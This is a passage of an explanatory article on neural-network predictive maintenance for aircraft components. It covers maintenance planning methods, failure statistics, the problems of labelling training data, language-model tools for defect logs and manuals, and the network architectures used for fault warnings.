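# Neural-network predictive maintenance for aircraft components: its promise and the evidence on safety and reliability

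## How is aircraft maintenance decided, and what would a prediction change?

Predictive maintenance means servicing or replacing a part because data indicate that it is likely to fail soon. In aviation, the data come mostly from onboard sensors and maintenance records. The forecast may come from a simple rule or from a neural network, a computer model that engineers fit to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Airlines, manufacturers and armed forces are interested in such forecasts partly because maintenance is expensive. According to *Predictive Maintenance Analytics and Implementation for Aircraft*, by Stanton, Munir and colleagues, airlines worldwide spent about $69 billion on maintenance, repair and overhaul in 2018, or 9% of their operating costs. Pavlyuk and Alomar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Aircraft Maintenance*, found 696 relevant publications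 from 1984 to 2024, with a marked acceleration after 2018 as deep learning (neural networks with many layers) reached the field.

Much of what the industry calls predictive maintenance involves no neural network. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, defines the term broadly as any use of monitoring technology or historical data to anticipate maintenance needs and so reduce breakdowns or needless routine work. An engineer who plots an engine's exhaust temperature and books a repair when it rises is doing predictive maintenance by this definition, but good results from that method are not evidence for neural networks.

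### Three older ways of looking after a part

Under hard-time maintenance, mechanics remove a part when it reaches a fixed limit of flight hours, flight cycles (one take-off and landing each) or calendar time, whatever its condition. Turbine discs, the heavy wheels that carry an engine's blades, have such limits because a disc that bursts at speed can throw fragments through the aircraft.

On-condition maintenance leaves a part in place for as long as it passes a recurring inspection or test. To check an engine bearing, for example, a mechanic pulls a magnetic plug from the oil system and looks for metal particles it has collected. If the plug is clean, the bearing stays in place. Because the inspections happen at fixed intervals, on-condition maintenance is also a form of scheduled maintenance.

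The meaning of "condition monitoring" has shifted. MSG-2, a maintenance planning method that US airlines and manufacturers completed in 1970, used the term for every item with neither a fixed limit nor a recurring inspection. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later reprinted the method in *Maintenance Review Board (MRB)* (1977). Under MSG-2, the airline let such an item run, repaired it after failure and monitored the failure statistics. This approach suits a cockpit radio with a working duplicate, for example. Pavlyuk and Alomar, by contrast, describe condition monitoring as a proactive or predictive process and give engine health monitoring as an example. "Condition-based maintenance" is a clearer name for work triggered by a part's measured condition, with or without a forecast.

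### How MSG-3 chooses the tasks

How a part on a modern airliner is maintained depends mainly on what happens when it fails. Maintenance tasks are chosen using MSG-3, a method developed by the third task force of the Maintenance Steering Group. Imibo's reference article *Maintenance Steering Group-3 (MSG-3)* dates the first version to 1980. MSG-3 starts from the functions of a system and ends with specific tasks, whereas MSG-2 started from individual parts and assigned each to a process.

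The analysts list a system's functions and the ways each can fail. For each failure, they ask whether the crew would notice it during normal duties. If so, they ask whether it directly endangers the flight and, if not, whether it restricts what the aircraft can do. If the crew would not notice it, they ask whether the hidden failure combined with one more failure would be dangerous. Their answers place each failure in one of five categories, officially numbered 5 to 9. ReliaSoft, a maker of reliability software, lists them as follows: evident safety, evident operational, evident economic, hidden safety and hidden economic. A broken reading lamp is an evident economic failure. A dead fire detector in an engine is a hidden safety failure (category 8) because nobody would notice it before a fire, so mechanics have to test the detector.

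The category determines the standard a maintenance task must meet. In the two safety categories, a task must keep the risk acceptably low, and if none can, the manufacturer must change the design. In the other three, a task must be worth its cost, and doing nothing until the component fails is an acceptable choice.

Manufacturers, operators and regulators contribute to the analysis, as described in the FAA's *Maintenance Review Boards, Maintenance Type Boards, and Original Equipment Manufacturer/Type Certificate Holder* (2024). The FAA approves the resulting report, and each airline bases its own maintenance programme on it. Under the FAA's *Reliability Program Methods* (2018), an airline with an accepted reliability programme may then change many tasks and intervals based on its own operating data without asking first, but it may not delete tasks in categories 5 and 8. How far monitoring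 may replace a required task is regulated separately.

### Why most failures cause delay and not danger

Few component failures threaten an aircraft directly. The MSG-2 planners had already noticed this, and they explained that engineers look for dangerous failures while designing an aircraft and remove most of them by adding duplicates or protective devices.

Thailand's aviation regulator, CAAT, describes two forms of redundancy, or duplication, in its *Condition Monitored Maintenance and Explanatory Handbook* (2017). With active redundancy, several units share the work all the time. With standby redundancy, only one runs, and the crew or an automatic system has to switch to the reserve when it fails. Either form can make a total loss much less likely. If each of two pumps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is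 1 in 100 million. But contaminated fluid or a repeated maintenance error can disable both pumps together. The reserve must also be working at the start of the flight, which is why MSG-3 places so much emphasis on hidden failures.

When one of the pumps fails, whether the aircraft may leave again depends on the minimum equipment list, which states which items may be out of order at departure and under what conditions. If the pump is on the list, the airline can put off the repair for a while; otherwise passengers have to wait for it. To gauge the inconvenience, MSG-2 used a repair time of half an hour as its threshold, roughly what fits into a normal stop between flights.

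Airlines measure the results of maintenance by dispatch reliability, the share of scheduled departures that are not cancelled or significantly delayed for technical reasons. The usual threshold for a significant delay is 15 minutes. Airlines also count unscheduled removals, in which mechanics remove a part outside the planned maintenance programme. Some of these parts then pass every workshop test, a result known as no fault found. The part may be healthy and the real fault in a connector or another unit, or the part may have an intermittent fault that appears only in the cold and vibration of flight. Either way, the airline has paid for a removal and a test and may still have the original problem.

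### Why a fixed replacement age often fails to help

Replacing parts at a fixed age makes sense if they become more likely to fail as they get older. People in the industry long assumed that nearly all parts did, but airlines' records undermined that assumption. By 1970, the MSG-2 planners were stating that the removal rates of complex components were usually unrelated to age.

The best-known evidence comes from Nowlan and Heap's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM)* (1978), a study sponsored by the US Department of Defense. For each type of component, the two United Airlines engineers plotted the conditional probability of failure against age. This is the chance that an item that has reached a given age will fail in the next short interval. The curves fell into six shapes.

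| Chance of failure as the item ages | Share of items |
|---|---|
| High when new, then level, then rising steeply (the "bathtub") | 4% |
| Level, then rising steeply | 2% |
| Rising slowly throughout, with no distinct wear-out age | 5% |
| Low when new, then rising quickly to a level | 7% |
| Level throughout | 14% |
| High when new, then falling to a level | 68% |

An age limit could help only with the items in the top three rows, 11% of the total. The other 89% had no age at which they began to wear out. The bathtub curve was rare, although engineering courses had treated it as typical. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* gives it a share of 3–4% across the United study and two others, by Broberg in 1973 and the US Navy in 1982.

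The mathematics of the level curve shows why early replacement is wasted on it. If an item fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per flight hour, the chance that it survives another $s$ hours, given that it has already survived $t$ hours, is

$$\frac{e^{-\lambda (t+s)}}{e^{-\lambda t}} = e^{-\lambda s}.$$

The age $t$ drops out, so an item that fails once per 10,000 hours on average has about a 1% chance of failing in the next 100 hours, whether it is new or has flown for 20,000 hours. For the 68% of items in the bottom row, replacement makes failure more likely, because the new unit is entering its riskiest period and the old one has already survived it. The usual explanation is that a complex unit contains many parts that fail for different reasons at different times, so no single age stands out. Simple parts with one dominant way of failing, such as metal fatigue, do have a wear-out age.

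The 89% is a share of types of item, so a turbine disc counts for no more in it than a minor valve. Although the MSG-2 planners were sceptical about overhaul, they still expected age to matter for airframe structure and the structural parts of engines, but only over very long lives. If a part is always removed at its limit, there is also no evidence of what would happen beyond it. The figure describes airliner components of half a century ago, and in Reliamag's *Rethinking Maintenance*, a career advocate of condition-based maintenance complains that other industries quote it as if it applied to all machinery.

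### What a warning could add

A component with no wear-out age may still show signs of damage before it fails. For example, a bearing may pick up a speck of grit in its first month or its tenth year, so across the fleet these failures look random with respect to age. But once the grit is there, the damage and the vibration grow together over, say, 50 flights. Mechanics can therefore learn a good deal about when the bearing will fail from its vibration, even though its age doesn't help them predict it.

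On-condition inspection already uses signs like these. Nowlan and Heap list four basic tasks of scheduled maintenance: inspecting for a "potential failure" (a detectable sign that failure is on its way), reworking an item at a set age, discarding it at a set age, and looking for hidden failures that have already happened. Inspections can miss damage that develops between them. If mechanics look at the bearing every 400 flights and the damage takes 50 flights to run its course, the chance that an inspection falls inside that window is only 1 in 8. A sensor that records every flight would collect data on about 50 flights in the same window. In 1970, the MSG-2 planners asked of each failure whether mechanics could detect the loss of resistance to it without taking the unit apart, and they hoped that onboard data systems would change many answers from no to yes.

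A prediction helps only if the fault leaves a trace in something the aircraft measures and the trace appears early enough to act on. The lead time is the time between an alert that a part needs attention and the failure it predicts. An hour may be enough for the crew to radio ahead, while two weeks may be enough for the airline to order a spare and do the work overnight. Some electronic failures are abrupt, and no model can predict them from sensor readings that look normal until the part fails.

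The more ambitious kind of forecast estimates a part's remaining useful life (RUL), which is the number of flight cycles or hours before the part fails or crosses a set limit. If a pump has flown 9,000 cycles and will fail at 9,120, its RUL is 120 cycles. A model has to estimate that number from the readings so far, and engineers can check the estimate only after the pump fails.

A neural network is one way to make the estimate. It is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the sensor readings by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple curve. The next layer does the same with the results, and the last layer gives an answer, perhaps an RUL of 80 cycles or a 70% chance of failure within ten flights. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. To train the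 network, engineers repeatedly feed in past cases with known outcomes, measure the error (often the squared difference between estimate and truth) and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. They then test the network on cases kept out of training, because a network can fit old cases closely and still do badly on new ones. Training doesn't require an understanding of why bearings wear, but it does require examples of things going wrong, which airline maintenance is meant to prevent.

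### Three promises

Advocates of predictive maintenance promise fewer disruptions, lower cost and fewer accidents, but an accurate model does not guarantee any of these. GAO mentions an airline that claims its predictive prompts are valid more than 95% of the time. This figure measures precision, the share of alerts that point to a real fault, but not recall, the share of real faults that an alert precedes. A system that issued one alert a year, and was correct each time, would have perfect precision but hardly any effect on the timetable.

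Evidence that prediction reduces disruptions would be a fall in technical delays, cancellations and unscheduled removals per thousand flights or flight hours, preferably measured against similar aircraft without the system over the same months. A before-and-after comparison is weaker because fleet age, season and environment can each change these rates, and the FAA advises airlines to adjust their reliability standards for all three. Unscheduled removals will also drop if an airline starts to log removals that follow an alert as planned work, even if mechanics are removing just as many parts. GAO also reports one company's estimate that predictive maintenance cut operational disruptions by 30–50%, but confirming it would require a comparison with similar aircraft over the same period.

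To judge whether prediction lowers costs, an airline has to weigh the savings on delays and emergency repairs against all the added costs. These include sensors, data links, analysts and training, as well as the useful life lost when the airline removes a part early and the workshop time spent on parts in which no fault is found. An airline can have fewer delays and still spend more overall. Whether prediction is worth it will depend on how much a delay costs that airline.

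The promise of fewer accidents is the hardest to test because accidents from component failure are so rare. If an airline made 500,000 flights a year and component failure caused a fatal accident once in 10 million flights (invented but not unreasonable figures), it would expect one such accident every twenty years. Even without a predictive system, it would have a 61% chance of getting through any given decade without one, so a decade without an accident after buying a system is very weak evidence that the system works. Direct evidence would have to come from accident or serious-incident rates across very large fleets over many years. Without that, persuasive evidence would be individual cases in which an alert led to the removal of a part whose failure would have endangered the aircraft, the workshop confirmed that the part was close to failing, and scheduled inspections would have missed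 it. An assessment must also count harm, such as mistakes that mechanics make during extra removals, or failures missed because someone relaxed an inspection in reliance on the model. A better delay record cannot substitute for this evidence, because redundancy means that most of the failures that cause delays would not have caused a crash.

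## What data do the models learn from?

To train a network that forecasts failures, engineers need readings from past flights and a record of what later happened to the part. The aircraft produces the readings automatically, but mechanics, storekeepers and workshops record the outcomes, usually for some other purpose, such as proving that a repair was legal or charging a customer for a spare. Many of the errors in the training data come from these outcome records.

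### What the aircraft records, and how late it arrives

| Source | Detail | What engineers can learn from it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | Selected readings at set moments | Exceeded limits, slow trends | Minutes |
| Full-flight recordings | About one reading a second | How a system behaves through a whole flight | One to two days |
| Flight-test recordings | Up to 100 readings a second | Healthy behaviour in fine detail | Hours to days |
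| Fault messages | One code for each failed self-check | Where the symptoms appeared | Minutes to hours |
| Flight hours and cycles | Running totals for each part | How much use a part has had | About a day |
| Removal records | One entry for each part taken off | Which part came off, and the stated reason | Days |
| Workshop reports | Findings on each part | What had failed, if anything | Weeks or months |

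Snapshots are short reports that a computer on the aircraft compiles at certain moments, such as in steady cruise or when a reading passes a limit. The aircraft sends them by satellite, so engineers on the ground may know of a problem before the plane lands. *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, by three Boeing engineers (Sindewald, Latini and Rice, 2025), describes snapshots as typically the most limited of the standard datasets. Changing what they contain requires a laborious software update. The 737 MAX can carry a newer onboard system that draws on as many parameters as a full-flight recording and can be changed wirelessly within days or weeks.

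Full-flight recordings come from devices such as the quick access recorder, which stores a subset of the aircraft's parameters about once a second. Because the files are large, the aircraft sends them after landing, and a ground system converts the raw binary into temperatures and pressures. Most research on prediction in commercial aviation uses these recordings.

One reading a second is enough to follow a temperature but not a vibration. A recorder must take more than two readings per cycle to capture an oscillation, so at one reading a second, anything faster than one cycle every two seconds disappears or shows up as a false slow wave. A valve that sticks for a third of a second may also leave no trace. Flight-test recordings, which sample faster, fill these gaps and show engineers clearly how parts normally behave. But test aircraft are few and most of their parts are new, so the recordings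 probably contain very few wear-out failures. Helicopter vibration monitors sample much faster still, because gears and bearings turn many times a second.

Fault messages come from computers that check the units connected to them. A message identifies the check that failed, but the cause may lie elsewhere. For example, one weak power supply can trigger messages from every unit it feeds. Asbach and Wade (2023), two Lockheed Martin engineers, report in *A Novel Operations-Based Application of Natural Language Processing* that a single flight often logs hundreds or even thousands of codes. They treated the codes as words and applied Word2Vec, a small neural network that gives each word a list of numbers, so that words with similar neighbours get similar lists. Codes that tend to appear alongside the same other codes therefore get similar lists, which can help an engineer trace a burst of messages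 to one cause.

Flight hours and cycles measure only how much a part has been used, but airlines record them for thousands of parts that have no sensor. *Data-Driven Predictive Maintenance for Aircraft Components Through Sparse Event Logs* (2026), a study from Istanbul Technical University and the maintenance company Turkish Technic, uses no sensor readings. The researchers merged ten years of installation and maintenance records from a fleet of more than 500 aircraft. Their models' inputs included the part's hours and cycles since installation, its age, the aircraft type, whether the part was new or repaired, and how often it had needed maintenance before.

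Boeing's work on a 737 MAX valve shows how the data sources depend on one another. The fan air modulating valve controls the cooling air that keeps hot air from the engine below 390 °F. A maintenance light linked to the valve became one of the main causes of schedule interruptions across the worldwide MAX fleet. Engineers could not determine why from sensor data, but the valve's supplier investigated and found that the usual fault was a torn actuator seal. Sindewald and colleagues report that only after this finding did Boeing's engineers write an alert that searched full-flight recordings for signs that a seal was starting to tear. They later moved the alert to the onboard system to avoid a delay of one to two days. The supplier has since redesigned the valve, so the old alert is useless on modified aircraft. The new valve does not fail in such a clear way, and Boeing expects to need measurements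 of the current in the valve's motor, which the aircraft does not yet record for this purpose.

### From a logbook entry to a label

A label is the correct answer that engineers attach to each training example. To make one, they take a removal record, use the part's serial number to find out which aircraft carried it and between which dates, and collect the recordings of those flights. Then they count backwards. If a part failed at cycle $c_f$, then at an earlier cycle $c$ its remaining useful life was $c_f - c$. For a yes-or-no warning with a horizon of $H$ flights, the label is

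$$y(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 0 \le c_f - c < H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The arithmetic is trivial, but deciding whether and when the part failed is hard. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a set of maintenance tests for language models, includes a real case that illustrates this difficulty.

On 5 April, a crew reported that their weather radar showed cloud in clear air. Mechanics replaced the radar's control panel and its transceiver, which sends and receives the pulses. The next crew saw the same false cloud. At the following stop, mechanics found burn marks where the antenna meets its drive unit and replaced both. On 9 April, another crew wrote that the radar was working poorly, so mechanics refitted the transceiver and cleaned its connectors. On 14 April, the fault returned with a failure code. Mechanics moved the transceiver to another aircraft, and the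 fault moved with it.

A program that treats every removal as a failure would mark all five parts as failed. An engineer who reads the whole case would be more careful:

| Part | Automatic label | Considered label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control panel, 5 April | Failed | Probably healthy | A later analysis attributed the suspect gain knob's behaviour to a normal automatic mode |
| First transceiver, 5 April | Failed | Unknown | The false cloud continued after its removal |
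| Antenna and drive unit, 5 April | Failed | Failed | Burn marks |
| Second transceiver, 14 April | Failed | Failed | The fault followed it to another aircraft |

The second transceiver was presumably the unit fitted on 5 April. If the aircraft made four flights a day, it flew about 36 times before that unit was replaced. With a horizon of ten flights, flights 27 to 36 get the label 1 and the rest get 0. But a crew had already complained on 9 April, after about 16 flights. If the engineer dates the failure to that complaint, flights 7 to 16 get the label 1, and the later flights should be left out because the part was already faulty. The two sets of positive examples share no flights. A model trained on the later set would learn to recognise a fault that pilots had already noticed, so its warnings would give no useful lead time.

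### What corrupts the labels

Removals that end in no fault found are a common problem. The part's last flights are wrongly labelled 1 if it was healthy, but if the fault was intermittent, engineers delete a correct 1 because the workshop test was clean. Scott, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Application of Natural Language Processing for Aircraft Defect Tracking in Maintenance Operations*, give an example from about 120,000 reports modelled on real fleet records, in which mechanics found no fault at first and the defect returned some days later. The six related reports were split between ATA chapters 27 (flight controls) and 29 (hydraulic power), which are the industry's standard numbers for aircraft systems. An analyst who counted defects by chapter, as reliability departments usually do, could have missed the pattern.

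Stores records can also be wrong about which part was replaced. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, studied 5,792 repairs of one type of cockpit display at GE Aerospace. They trained networks to identify from written reports which of two assemblies the workshop had replaced, and took the labels from the spares it had issued. In an earlier version of the data, GE engineers and an academic colleague reviewed all 168 cases in which a model's answer, based on the technician's report, disagreed with the label. They judged 35 to be the model's mistakes and seven to be faults that no category covered. In the other 126, the model's answer matched the report but the stores record did not. In 61 of those, the technician had described a faulty part but the stores had issued no replacement. The audit shows that some of a model's apparent errors are errors in the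 records, but not how common bad labels are overall, because the reviewers could see the model's answer as they judged and did not check the cases in which model and label agreed.

Parts that mechanics replace before they fail cause a less obvious problem. Suppose an airline fits five identical pumps. Two fail, at 4,000 and 6,000 flight hours, and the other three are still running when mechanics take them off at 8,000. An analyst who averages only the failures gets a life of 5,000 hours, although three of the five pumps have already outlasted it. Statisticians call the three unfinished lives censored: the analyst knows that each pump survived 8,000 hours, but not how much longer it would have lasted. The remedy is to give each kind of observation its own term in the quantity that the model maximises,

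$$\log L = \sum_{\text{failed}} \log f(t_i) + \sum_{\text{censored}} \log S(t_i),$$

where $f(t)$ is the probability density of failure at age $t$ and $S(t)$ is the chance of surviving beyond it. If the pumps fail at a constant rate $\lambda$, this becomes $d\log\lambda - \lambda T$ for $d$ failures in $T$ total hours, which is greatest at $\lambda = d/T$. Here that is 2 failures in 34,000 hours, or a mean life of 17,000 hours, more than three times the naive answer. DeepHit, one of the neural networks in *Data-Driven Predictive Maintenance for Aircraft Components Through Sparse Event Logs*, trains on the same two kinds of term without assuming a constant rate.

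This correction works only if parts are removed for reasons unrelated to their condition, such as reaching a fixed age. If an airline removes its noisiest pumps, treating them as healthy survivors makes the remaining pumps look safer than they are. Successful alerts create the same kind of record, because mechanics remove the part before it fails. Unless the workshop looks for the predicted damage and records what it finds, a working alert gradually reduces the data available to train later models.

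Failures are also scarce. Suppose 200 aircraft each fly 1,500 flights and 3,000 hours a year, and each has one pump that fails once per 10,000 hours. The fleet then has 60 pump failures a year. With a ten-flight horizon, 600 of the 300,000 flights, or 0.2%, get the label 1, and a model that never gave a warning would be 99.8% accurate. This is one reason so many researchers work with simulated engines, which they can run to failure as often as they like. The Turkish dataset has 35,005 records, but they are spread very unevenly over 80 part numbers, and the researchers warn that fewer than 100 maintenance records for a part is too few to capture its important failure modes. The part's age was missing from 58% of the records, so they filled the gaps with the average. Their label also separates parts in service from parts that mechanics removed or worked on, so the models forecast maintenance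 in general. Such forecasts help a planner who has to stock spares, but they don't show whether a part is about to break.

### What written defect reports add

Pilots and mechanics write down many things that sensors miss, such as smells, noises, and leaking coffee makers. Language models can turn these descriptions into categories that a computer can count. Their performance depends heavily on when the pilot or mechanic wrote the text.

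Each repair in the GE study comes with a customer's complaint, a technician's report and a repair entry. In an invented example from Ihshaish and colleagues, the customer complains that a display goes blank intermittently, the technician traces the fault to the processor and finds the key panel serviceable, and the repair entry states that the workshop replaced the processor. The researchers scored their models by macro-F1, which calculates $2PR/(P+R)$ from the precision $P$ and recall $R$ for each category, then averages the results so that a rare category counts as much as a common one. A neural network that read the text in sequence scored 0.33 on the complaints, 0.78 on the technicians' reports and 0.91 on the repair entries, compared with 0.15 for always guessing the most common category.

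A workshop that wants to order spares before the display arrives has only the complaint, so 0.33 is the relevant score. The 0.91 score came from text written during or after the repair. Changing the model did little to close the gap, with a largest improvement of 0.09. A simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.36, 0.78 and 0.89 on the same three texts, slightly better than the network on complaints. The results cover one type of display and about a dozen technicians. They suggest that asking customers better questions may help more than using a larger network, but nobody has tested that at GE.

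Models that score well on records of finished repairs can still be useful for sorting old records into consistent training labels. *LogSyn* (Agarwal, Chatterjee and Chatterjee, 2025) gave a general-purpose language model two or three examples and had it sort 6,169 logbook entries, mostly from Cessna 172 light aircraft, into eight categories. The model's accuracy was 90%, but its macro-F1, which weights all categories equally, was only 0.76 because it did worse on rare categories. Leaking seals and gaskets made up 56% of the entries, and fuel-system faults less than 1%. The reference labels are also questionable, because Google's Gemini model produced the first version and the researchers corrected only the labels they thought were wrong. Gemini was also one of the two models used for the sorting, so some of the measured agreement may come from Gemini reproducing its own labels.

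Maintenance log entries have to be cleaned before they can be sorted. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a study from the car industry, tested language models on six kinds of error, including typing mistakes, missing fields, near-duplicates and wrong dates. The models handled generic errors well, but errors that required specialist knowledge remained difficult.

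*Predicting Maintenance Actions from Historical Logs using Domain-Specific LLMs* (Kumar, Farahat and Gupta, 2026) used the same light-aircraft logbook to test how well models could write the repair entry from the description of the problem. After training on part of the logbook, the best small model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.36 to 0.41. Its BLEU score, which rewards longer matching phrases, remained low, rising from 0.04 to 0.08. Neither score shows whether the repair would have worked. For example, "replaced left fuel pump" and "replaced right fuel pump" share most of their words, but replacing the wrong pump would leave the fault on the aircraft. The study also left out 736 of the 3,595 distinct problems because mechanics had recorded between two and 19 different actions for each, although these are probably the problems on which a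 mechanic would most like advice.

A more practical target is the disruption that a defect will cause once it has occurred and been reported. Scott, Steringa and colleagues (2025), in *Automated aircraft defect risk analysis utilising maintenance and pilot reports*, trained language models on tens of thousands of reports, with the actual delay or cancellation as the label. The models sorted reports into low and high impact with 72% accuracy, rising to 90% when the researchers kept only the more confident answers. How useful the higher figure is depends on how many reports remain after that selection.

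### Finding the same defect twice

Airlines already use language models to spot repeat defects. The task is harder than it sounds, because one mechanic writes "lamp" and another "light", a third writes in Portuguese, and a fourth files the report under the wrong chapter. A computer therefore needs a measure of similarity that does not depend on exact words. Scott and colleagues turned words into lists of numbers with Word2Vec and compared two lists $a$ and $b$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

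$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In their reports, "rudder" lies closer to "actuator" than "seat" or "lamp" does, so a pilot's remark about the rudder and a mechanic's note about an actuator can come up together.

*Transforming repetitive defect detection at TUI Airline with Artificial Intelligence* (Kropp and Graesch, 2025) describes Lufthansa Technik's commercial tool, which TUI's airlines helped to develop and which processes entries in several steps. A language model translates each entry into English, and another model discards routine servicing such as topping up oil. The software then corrects the ATA chapter and replaces the various names for a component with a standard one. By default, it flags three defects within ten days in the same part of the same aircraft's systems, but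 users can change that rule. More than 20 airlines have the tool, according to Aviation Week's *Lufthansa Technik Debuts Aviatar’s First AI Tool*. In the same article, the tool's product lead says that it greatly reduces the workload of maintenance control centres. Neither article gives a figure for how many repeat defects the tool finds or misses.

Similar tools are spreading. A*STAR's *From Logs to Insights* reports that engineers at SIA Engineering in Singapore have used one since 2022, first for one family of narrowbody aircraft and later for three more. Republic Airways has chosen a Collins Aerospace product for its fleet of more than 200 Embraer jets, according to Aviation Week's *Republic Airways Taps New Collins App For Maintenance Log Insights*. Adoption on this scale suggests that engineers find the tools helpful, but it doesn't show how accurate the tools are. The tools also start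 from defects that people have already reported, so they may prevent repeated repairs of the same fault but cannot warn engineers before it first occurs.

### What manuals can and cannot supply

An airliner's manuals contain the manufacturer's knowledge of how its systems should work. The fault isolation manual links symptoms and message numbers to possible causes and to the checks that tell them apart. One entry quoted in *CAMB* covers an autothrottle that will not arm, and gives the related message number, the failed check that triggers the message and the connector pins involved. The component maintenance manual gives a workshop the test procedures and acceptable limits for a single part.

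The most common way to use language models with manuals is retrieval. Software cuts the manuals into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers. When a mechanic asks a question, the software converts it the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers. A language model then writes an answer from those passages. The answer can be no better than the passages. Zhang and colleagues tested eight systems for finding passages and concluded that the systems were better at matching similar wording than at finding the right fact. The systems retrieved at least one correct cause in only 18–32% of 50 real troubleshooting cases.

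They also tested language models. On nearly 8,000 multiple-choice questions, the best model answered 69% correctly. It scored above 80% on the Airbus A320, but no model reached 60% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet, which suggests that the models lacked knowledge of less common aircraft. When asked for the next likely causes in the 50 troubleshooting cases, the models scored between 26 and 58 out of 100. When asked whether a fault description matched an entry in the manual, they were right between 42% and 87% of the time. Three of every four pairs were mismatches, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 75%, and eight of the 13 models did worse than that. The models all dated from July 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

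Finding the right manual page quickly is valuable. AirPro News' *WebAI Frontline Cuts Aircraft Manual Search To 20 Minutes* (2026) reports that one product, which searches 34,000 pages on a tablet without an internet connection, cut the search time for an engine change from 16 hours to 20 minutes. But this search happens after someone has decided to change the engine. Neither the time saved nor any score for answering questions from manuals is evidence that the software can predict which engine will fail.

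Manuals contribute to prediction more directly when engineers use them to build a physics model, which calculates how a healthy part should behave. Boeing's *Predictive Maintenance Newsletter* describes alerts that the company is developing for the 787's ram air door actuators, using a model based on the component maintenance manual. These actuators move the doors that let outside air into the cooling system. To use invented numbers, if the model calculates that a healthy actuator should move a door in 12 seconds under the day's conditions and the recording shows 15, the difference may be a sign of wear. Because the method doesn't need examples of past failures, it is attractive for new aircraft and rare faults. However, Boeing acknowledges that a model designed for steady conditions, such as cruise, may be wrong when conditions change quickly.

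The manual does not state how often an actuator that is three seconds slow goes on to fail, or how soon. A fault isolation manual may list five causes for a symptom, but an airline needs its own records to know whether one of them accounts for most cases in its fleet. Nowlan and Heap needed years of data on component removals to draw their failure curves. A language model trained on every manual for an aircraft still lacks this information, so any failure rate it gives without service data is a guess.

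Manuals may add little once an airline has enough repair records, even for understanding mechanics' language. Ihshaish and colleagues compared word lists trained only on GE's repair entries with lists trained on manuals, standards, other aviation documents and Wikipedia. On GE's repair entries, the network scored 0.905 with the GE-only lists and 0.910 with the broader ones, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

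## How does a neural network produce a fault warning?

Engineers train neural networks on aircraft data for three main tasks. Anomaly detection measures how far a flight departs from healthy behaviour, classification estimates the chance that a part will fail within the next $N$ flights, and regression estimates the part's remaining useful life. The choice often depends on how many failures the maintenance records contain. An airline with two recorded failures of a valve has too few examples to train a classifier, but it can train an anomaly detector on thousands of healthy flights.

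| Task | Training data | Output | Training loss | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Healthy flights | Distance from normal | Squared prediction or reconstruction error | Alerts for harmless changes, such as a new route |
| Classification | Flights labelled by whether a failure soon followed | Probability of failure within $N$ flights | Class-weighted cross-entropy | Fits the quirks of a few past failures |
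| RUL regression | Histories of parts that ran to failure | Flights left | Squared error in flights | Averages very different futures |

Training reduces a quantity called the loss. Software then turns the network's output into an alert, usually by smoothing the output over several flights and comparing the result with a threshold.

### How a network reads a flight

A plain neural network handles long recordings poorly because each unit in its first layer needs a separate weight for every reading. In *Machine Learning for Predictive Maintenance*, a master's thesis on the air valves of KLM's Boeing 747s, IJzermans (2018) calculates that 10,000 readings from each of five sensors would require 50,000 weights per unit. Flights also differ in length, so the weight for the 600th reading might apply to a taxiing aircraft on one flight and a climbing aircraft on another.

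A convolutional network avoids both problems by sliding a short filter along the recording. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 subtracts each reading from the one two steps later. For pressures of 40, 40, 40, 36 and 32, it gives 0, −4 and −8, so it responds to a sudden drop wherever it occurs in the flight. Training sets the weights, and later layers combine the outputs of many filters to detect longer patterns.

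A recurrent network reads one time step after another and carries a memory forward. The most common kind in this field is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which updates its memory $c$ by

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t .$$

Here $g_t$ is new information from the current readings. The network also calculates $f_t$ and $i_t$, two numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new information to add. If $f_t$ is 0.99 at every one-second step, only 0.2% of the original memory remains after ten minutes.

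A transformer compares all the time steps directly. For each step, it assigns a weight to every step in the recording and takes the weighted average, a procedure called attention. It can therefore link a valve command at the top of the climb to a pressure drop four minutes later without passing the information through hundreds of intermediate steps. But 10,000 readings make 100 million pairs, so designers often group neighbouring readings into patches. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested grouping on three networks in *Pneuma*, a benchmark that covers 71,451 flights by Airbus and Boeing airliners, and found that some grouping reduced the errors of all three.

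### From a pressure reading to an alert

Jet engines supply hot compressed air, known as bleed air, to pressurise the cabin and keep ice off the wings. A regulating valve holds this air near a set pressure as engine conditions change. IJzermans describes the bleed system as one of the main contributors to unscheduled ground time worldwide. At KLM, mechanics replaced bleed system parts only after the aircraft had signalled a fault.

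If the bleed pressure on the left engine averages 41 psi during a cruise, that figure alone doesn't show whether the valve is healthy, because normal pressure depends on engine speed, altitude and the part of the compressor that supplies the air. One remedy is to compare readings taken under similar conditions. Ürgen and Altınel (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance*, used a clustering algorithm to sort simulated engine data into six flight regimes. They then replaced each reading $x$ with $(x-\mu_r)/\sigma_r$, where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation in its regime. IJzermans used a simpler reference on a four-engined aircraft, subtracting the average of the other three engines from an engine's reading.

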